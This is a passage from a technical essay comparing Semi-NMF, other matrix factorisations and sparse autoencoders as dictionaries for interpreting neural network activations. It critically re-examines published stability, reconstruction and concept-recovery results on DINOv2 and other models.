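Removing any one of the six "an" neurons did almost no damage, but removing several together did, which supports treating groups of neurons as units. Shilov and colleagues didn't test Semi-NMF, but their tests would work on its atoms with little change. One could set the 143 neurons of a "Wednesday" atom to zero on ordinary sentences about Wednesdays, then keep those neurons and remove the rest of the layer.

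## Deciding whether to use a sparse autoencoder instead

Semi-NMF beat sparse autoencoders at steering Llama and Gemma, but in one comparison the data gave it an advantage, and in the other there were too few tokens to train the autoencoders well. A fairer test would give every method the same large set of activations. The closest attempts use vision models, and their results conflict on which dictionaries are stable.

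### PCA, K-means and NMF

The 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues did not include an autoencoder, but it used measures that later work adopted. NMF came between PCA and K-means on reconstruction and sparsity, much as it had for fidelity in ICE. The table below gives three further measures for three image classifiers, and lower is better for all of them.

| Measure | Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
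|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Shift in distribution | EfficientNetV2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Shift in distribution | ResNet50 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Shift in distribution | MobileNetV2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Distance from real activations | EfficientNetV2 | 2.44 | 1.76 | 1.98 |
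| Distance from real activations | ResNet50 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Distance from real activations | MobileNetV2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Instability measures how much the atoms differ between subsets of 1,000 images, after the best one-to-one matching. The shift in distribution is a Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the reconstructed activations would have to move to match the distribution of the real ones. The last measure is how far each reconstruction lies from nearby real activations. K-means does well on this measure because it reconstructs every input as a cluster centre, and NMF does equally well on ResNet50 and MobileNetV2.

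The instability scores exaggerate the advantage of K-means and NMF over PCA. ResNet50's last layer has no negative activations, so its K-means and NMF atoms have no negative entries, which raises the similarity expected by chance to about 0.75 for the random vectors described earlier. If instability is one minus the cosine similarity, NMF's score of 0.14 means a similarity of 0.86, which is 44% of the way from 0.75 to perfect agreement. PCA's similarity is only 0.62, but its chance level is close to zero, so it is roughly 62% of the way. Correcting for chance might well reverse the ranking of NMF and PCA, although real activations are more skewed than the random vectors, so the correct baseline could be quite different.

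These dictionaries were also small. K-means gives each input a single non-zero code, so its 95% share of zeros implies about 20 atoms.

### Two thousand atoms for DINOv2

In 2025 Fel and colleagues compared Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF with several sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, using all of ImageNet. A "vanilla" autoencoder penalises the sum of its codes. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest codes and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each atom. The researchers fitted the two factorisations by gradient descent with an ℓ₁ penalty. Every dictionary had 2,000 atoms, and 90% of the codes were zero.

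| Measure | Semi-NMF | Convex-NMF | Vanilla SAE | TopK SAE | JumpReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.674 | 0.555 | 0.839 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| Stability | 0.925 | 0.933 | 0.710 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
| Distance of atoms from real data | 0.430 | 0.087 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Coherence | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.838 | 0.728 | 0.560 |
| Stable rank | 5.38 | 6.65 | 86.8 | 141.6 | 128.0 |
| Effective rank | 186 | 289 | 363 | 372 | 371 |
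| Dead atoms | 6.4% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 90% sparsity, about 200 atoms are still active for each token, which here is one image patch. That is far too many to read as a list of concepts. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about dictionaries that describe each patch with ten or twenty atoms.

The autoencoders reach a much higher R² than Semi-NMF. Without a penalty, Semi-NMF with 2,000 atoms could fit this layer perfectly, so its R² of 0.674 reflects the ℓ₁ penalty and an imperfect optimiser. Part of the loss comes from the penalty shrinking the codes, which doesn't make the atoms worse. But the vanilla autoencoder has the same kind of penalty and still reaches 0.839, so shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

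The difference between Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF is more surprising. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations first, which normally includes centring, so Convex-NMF's constraint should not reduce R² in principle. The 12-point difference in R² between the two methods must then come from the penalty or the optimiser.

The distance from real data is one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and the most similar activation in the dataset, averaged over atoms. Convex-NMF's 0.087 means that nearly every atom closely resembles some real patch. A low distance can be a bad sign for a parts-based dictionary, although Fel and colleagues treat it as a virtue because a direction unlike any real activation may not engage anything in the model. If every activation were an equal sum of five concepts with orthogonal directions, each true direction would have a cosine similarity of 1/√5 with the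 activations that contain it. A dictionary of the true directions would then have a distance of 0.55, almost exactly the TopK score, while a dictionary of whole patches would score zero.

Connectivity, a measure of the codes, is 0.243 for Semi-NMF and 0.002 for TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret a high value as many concepts combining freely, but their formula is one minus the share of atom pairs that are ever active together, so a high value means fewer pairs occur together. About 24% of Semi-NMF's pairs never do, and roughly half of those include a dead atom, one that is never active.

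The other measure, negative interference, adds up cases where two atoms are active together but point in opposing directions. It is 0.005 for Semi-NMF and 135.7 for TopK. These values suggest that the penalty removed nearly all the cancellation that makes unpenalised Semi-NMF hard to interpret. But the measure depends on the scale of the codes, so part of the difference may come from how each method scales them.

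### Is Semi-NMF really more stable?

The stability figures are the best argument in the table for matrix factorisation. Each is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms across four runs that differ only in their random seed. Fel and colleagues interpret TopK's score of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear when the seed changes and the other half are new. An average can't show that, because it would be the same if every atom had a match with a similarity of 0.54.

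Semi-NMF's high score could also come from similarity among its atoms. Coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms of a dictionary, so a value of 0.999 means that at least one pair is almost identical or almost exactly opposite. If many atoms were copies of one another, or all shared one large component, two runs would match easily without finding the same concepts.

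The stable rank shows that a single shared component can't be the answer. It is the sum of the squared singular values of *D* divided by the largest of them:

$$s = \frac{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

If every atom has length one, the numerator is *k*, so σ₁² = *k*/*s*. The largest singular value limits how strongly the atoms can line up with any unit vector *u*:

$$\frac1k\sum_j (d_j\cdot u)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_1^2}{k} \;=\; \frac1s .$$

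Now let *u* point along the average atom *d̄*. The length of *d̄* is the average of the *d<sub>j</sub>* · *u*, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} d_i\cdot d_j \;=\; \lVert \bar d\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac1s \;=\; \frac{1}{5.38} \;\approx\; 0.19 .$$

The left-hand side is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms, including each atom paired with itself, which hardly matters with 2,000 atoms. The bound on the squares also limits how much a shared direction can add to the stability score. If two runs had only that direction in common, their matched atoms would have an average similarity of at most 0.19. This holds even if reversed atoms count as matches. The published formula allows such matches, but they shouldn't count when the codes are non-negative.

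How similar two runs' atoms look by chance depends heavily on how many dimensions the atoms actually occupy. If each run places 2,000 atoms at random in the same five dimensions, an atom's nearest neighbour in the other run has an average cosine similarity to it of about 0.98. The average falls to about 0.86 in ten dimensions and 0.24 in two hundred.

The published ranks don't settle this. Effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread, and it counts small ones generously. At least two very different dictionaries would have Semi-NMF's stable rank of 5.38 and effective rank of 186:

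| Where the atoms' squared length lies | Rough stability by chance |
|---|---|
| 19% along one direction, the rest spread evenly over about 190 others | 0.4 |
| 93% along five directions, the rest spread evenly over about 360 others | 0.9 |

A stability of 0.925 would be impressive in the first case but barely better than chance in the second. TopK's atoms are spread over many more dimensions, so its chance level is probably around 0.3, and its stability of 0.542 reflects some real agreement. These numbers don't show which method is more stable after correcting for chance.

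Shuffling the columns of *A*, the baseline suggested earlier, would be too easy to beat here because it destroys the low-dimensional structure as well as the concepts. A better baseline multiplies one run's dictionary on the left by a random *k* × *k* rotation, rescales the new atoms to length one, and matches them with the other run's atoms. The rotation mixes the atoms but preserves their span and the dictionary's singular values, although the rescaling can then change the singular values. This baseline takes minutes to compute and should be reported with any stability score for a dictionary with a low stable rank.

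### Archetypal autoencoders

Fel and colleagues wanted to combine an autoencoder's reconstruction quality with Convex-NMF's stability, so they applied Convex-NMF's constraint to the autoencoder's dictionary and left the encoder unchanged. In the resulting archetypal autoencoder, *D* = *WA*, and the weights of each atom sum to one.

With 250 million tokens and 2,000 atoms, *W* would have 5 × 10¹¹ entries and take up 2 TB. The method therefore replaces *A* with a matrix *C* of 32,000 K-means centres. Averages of averages can't reach the most extreme activations, so the relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small correction:

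$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

Training adjusts *W* and Λ but leaves *C* fixed. The published code limits the length of each row of Λ to δ, which is 1 by default. A typical standardised activation in this layer has a length of about √768, or 28, so the correction is small by comparison. K-means worked better for choosing *C* than the four alternatives tested, which included outlier detection and a convex hull in ten dimensions.

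On DINOv2, RA-SAE reached an R² of 0.893, almost the same as TopK's. Its stability was 0.927, and its distance from real data was 0.060. By these measures it combines the strengths of both methods, but its stable rank is 5.89, so its stability needs the same check against chance as Semi-NMF's.

There is also reason to doubt that the constraint itself produces the stability. Centring the data also centres the K-means centres around the origin, so the atoms can point in any direction that the centres span. The constraint limits only the atoms' length, and larger codes can make up for that.

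The starting point seems a likelier cause. The published code initialises *W* as an identity matrix, so each atom starts at the corresponding centre. If the four runs reused the same centres, they all started with the same dictionary, and the seed affected only the encoder and the order of the data. Giving ordinary TopK autoencoders the same starting atoms would show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint.

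The paper's stability theorem doesn't help either. It limits the distance between dictionaries from two runs on identical data to 2√*k* times the Frobenius norm of the whole data matrix. But each atom is an average of activations, so it can't be longer than the longest activation, and any two such dictionaries differ by at most 2√*k* times that much smaller length. The theorem's limit therefore holds even for two completely unrelated sets of atoms.

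Another benchmark gives stronger evidence for RA-SAE. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the atom best aligned with the class's weight vector in the final layer of a classifier, then averaged these alignments. With 32,000 atoms, RA-SAE averaged 0.56 against TopK's 0.17 on ConvNeXt, 0.62 against 0.31 on ResNet50, and 0.50 against 0.29 on a vision transformer. Part of this gain may also come from starting at cluster centres, since classifiers tend to group images of the same class together in their last layer. With only 512 atoms, the loosest version of RA-SAE did worse than TopK on ConvNeXt (0.12 against 0.17). The benchmark didn't include Semi-NMF or Convex-NMF.

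### Recovering known objects

Most of these measures compare a dictionary with itself or with the data, because nobody knows which concepts DINOv2 uses. To test the methods against known concepts, Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of artificial pictures. Each picture is a collage of four objects, such as gems or cocktails, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. They ran the pictures through a vision model, averaged the activations over each picture, and gave every method as many atoms as there were objects in the set. For each object, they then found the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present.

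| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-NMF | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.763 |
| K-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| Archetypal SAE, without Λ | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

Semi-NMF does slightly better than TopK on all four models. But the accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most objects are absent from most pictures. With *c* objects in the set, always answering "absent" is right 1 − 4/*c* of the time, which is 0.56 for nine objects and 0.80 for twenty. Setting the threshold above every code always gives this answer, so no method can score much lower.

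Convex-NMF appears to do little more than answer "absent" every time. On ResNet50, it scored 0.61 on flowers, 0.69 on landscapes, between 0.76 and 0.77 on seven other sets, and 0.81 on the remaining three. Always answering "absent" would score 0.60, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.80 on sets of 10, 13, 17 and 20 objects. If those are the true sizes, this baseline averages about 0.75. Semi-NMF is then about a third of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, TopK a little less, and the archetypal autoencoder about four-fifths.

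This result also suggests that building atoms from real activations isn't enough by itself, since Convex-NMF does that too and came last. TopK sparsity alone isn't enough either. Combining the two works very well on these pictures, perhaps because of the starting point again, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

### A second comparison on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues included Semi-NMF as a baseline for DUNE, their method for splitting neurons, using DINOv2's final layer and 6,144 atoms. Three vision-language models compared pairs of units from different methods. For each pair, they saw the nine images that most strongly activated each unit and chose the more coherent set.

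| Method | R² | Classification accuracy | Judges' win rate | Label predicts activation | Similarity of top 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 1.00 | 84.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 59.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.57 | 78.3% | 78.1% | 25.7 | 55.9 |
| TopK SAE | 0.89 | 82.2% | 47.4% | 26.7 | 61.4 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.85 | 81.3% | 55.8% | 33.0 | 64.8 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 0.90 | 82.9% | 57.0% | 31.8 | 65.5 |

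Semi-NMF won more of these contests than any other method, including DUNE itself (66.9%), but it did much worse on the other measures. The fifth column shows how well a one-concept label predicts a unit's activation across all the held-out pictures, and Semi-NMF falls behind all three autoencoders in the table. The last column is the average similarity of a unit's 30 strongest pictures, as measured by a separate image model, and Semi-NMF scores below even the original neurons. Its atoms may be very coherent at their very highest activations but quickly become less so below them.

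The judges' preference didn't hold for a supervised vision transformer. Semi-NMF won 46.6% of its contests there and ranked eighth of twelve, and its labels predicted activations much worse than TopK's did (14.6 against 34.1).

The comparison is uneven. Bağcı and colleagues fitted Semi-NMF to only the 400,000 tokens that GPU memory allowed, a limit they could have avoided by working in batches. They trained the autoencoders on about 2.6 million tokens, two from each ImageNet picture. Sparsity also differed, since they allowed most autoencoders 20 active atoms per token but allowed archetypal autoencoders 10% of the dictionary, which would be about 614.

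They measured stability in the same way as Fel and colleagues, with very different results:

| Method | 2,000 atoms (Fel and colleagues) | 6,144 atoms (Bağcı and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.773 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.812 |
| Vanilla SAE | 0.710 | 0.133 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 0.134 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.869 |

TopK now ranks above Semi-NMF, and the vanilla autoencoder has fallen from third to last. The dictionary size, sparsity, amount of data and tuning all changed between the studies, so it's hard to tell which of them matters. Stability depends on more than the method, so it is worth measuring Semi-NMF's stability on the activations being studied before choosing it for that reason. Only the archetypal autoencoder scored well both times, and it may have benefited from a common starting point in both studies.

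### How much large-scale evidence there is

In their survey, Barez and colleagues caution that systematic large-scale comparisons of Semi-NMF with autoencoders remain limited. This caution is somewhat more credible because two of the survey's authors, Shafran and Geva, developed the Semi-NMF method for MLP neurons. It applies best to language models. For vision, the 2025 comparison used a very large dataset, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations clearly better at the same sparsity on all four models tested.

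The survey also describes weaknesses in autoencoders. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features recur with a new seed, and that common, clear features are the most likely to recur. They warn that differences between types of autoencoder may be smaller than differences between seeds of the same type, and that few comparisons check for this. In badly tuned autoencoders, 10% to 50% of the atoms can be dead.

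Sparse autoencoders can also show absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where a more specific feature is active. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because the feature for "short" already includes part of its direction. This uses one fewer active atom, so training for sparsity encourages it. Semi-NMF with an ℓ₁ penalty also favours fewer active atoms and probably has the same problem, although nobody seems to have checked.

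If the concept is known in advance, Barez and colleagues recommend neither matrix factorisation nor a sparse autoencoder. With labelled examples, a simple linear probe has detected concepts better than autoencoders, and it doesn't require choosing *k* or a sparsity level. An unsupervised dictionary is worth the extra work when the goal is to find out which concepts are present.

For that kind of exploration, the amount of data is probably the best basis for choosing. With a few hundred sentences or pictures about one topic, Semi-NMF is quick to fit and needs little tuning, while a new autoencoder may not train properly. Autoencoders have a better track record with many millions of tokens and thousands of atoms. Researchers have already published trained autoencoders for popular language models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so the choice is often between a ready-made general dictionary and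 a small one fitted to the specific question.

### One pass or a search for the codes

The two approaches also differ in how they code a new input. An autoencoder computes each code in one step, as max(0, *a* · *e* + *b*), where the weights *e* and offset *b* are learned. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders then set some codes to zero. Semi-NMF is slower because it searches for the codes that best reconstruct the input from its dictionary.

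Some codes are beyond a single step. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and suppose that we want the smallest total code. For an activation (*a*₁, *a*₂) with no negative entries, the solver returns

$$z_1=\max(0,\,a_1-a_2),\qquad z_2=\max(0,\,a_2-a_1),\qquad z_3=\min(a_1,\,a_2).$$

An encoder can compute the first two codes exactly, but not the third, which should be positive only when both neurons are active. For that code to stay at zero on (*t*, 0) however large *t* is, the weight on neuron 1 can't be positive, and by the same argument neither can the weight on neuron 2. But then activating both neurons can't raise the code either, so any encoder for this atom will be wrong on some inputs. For example, an encoder with weights of 1 and an offset of −1 gives the correct code for (1, 1) and (1, 0), but it gives 0 for (0.5, 0.5), where both neurons are active, and 2 for (3, 0), where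 only one is.

A sparse autoencoder can miss a concept because of its encoder, even when its dictionary contains the right atom. To check, one can keep the dictionary and solve for the codes instead of using the encoder. If the concept then appears, the dictionary already contained it. Barez and colleagues cite similar evidence, from comparisons with older dictionary-learning methods, that the autoencoder's main advantage is speed, which may come with some loss of sparsity.

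With 2,000 atoms and 768 dimensions, the encoder takes about 1.5 million multiplications per token. Each projected-gradient step takes about twice that, so a hundred steps take about 200 times as many. For a few thousand inputs, the difference is only seconds, and the exact codes are worth having. The encoder is usually the only practical option for monitoring a model's activations while it runs or for coding a whole training set.
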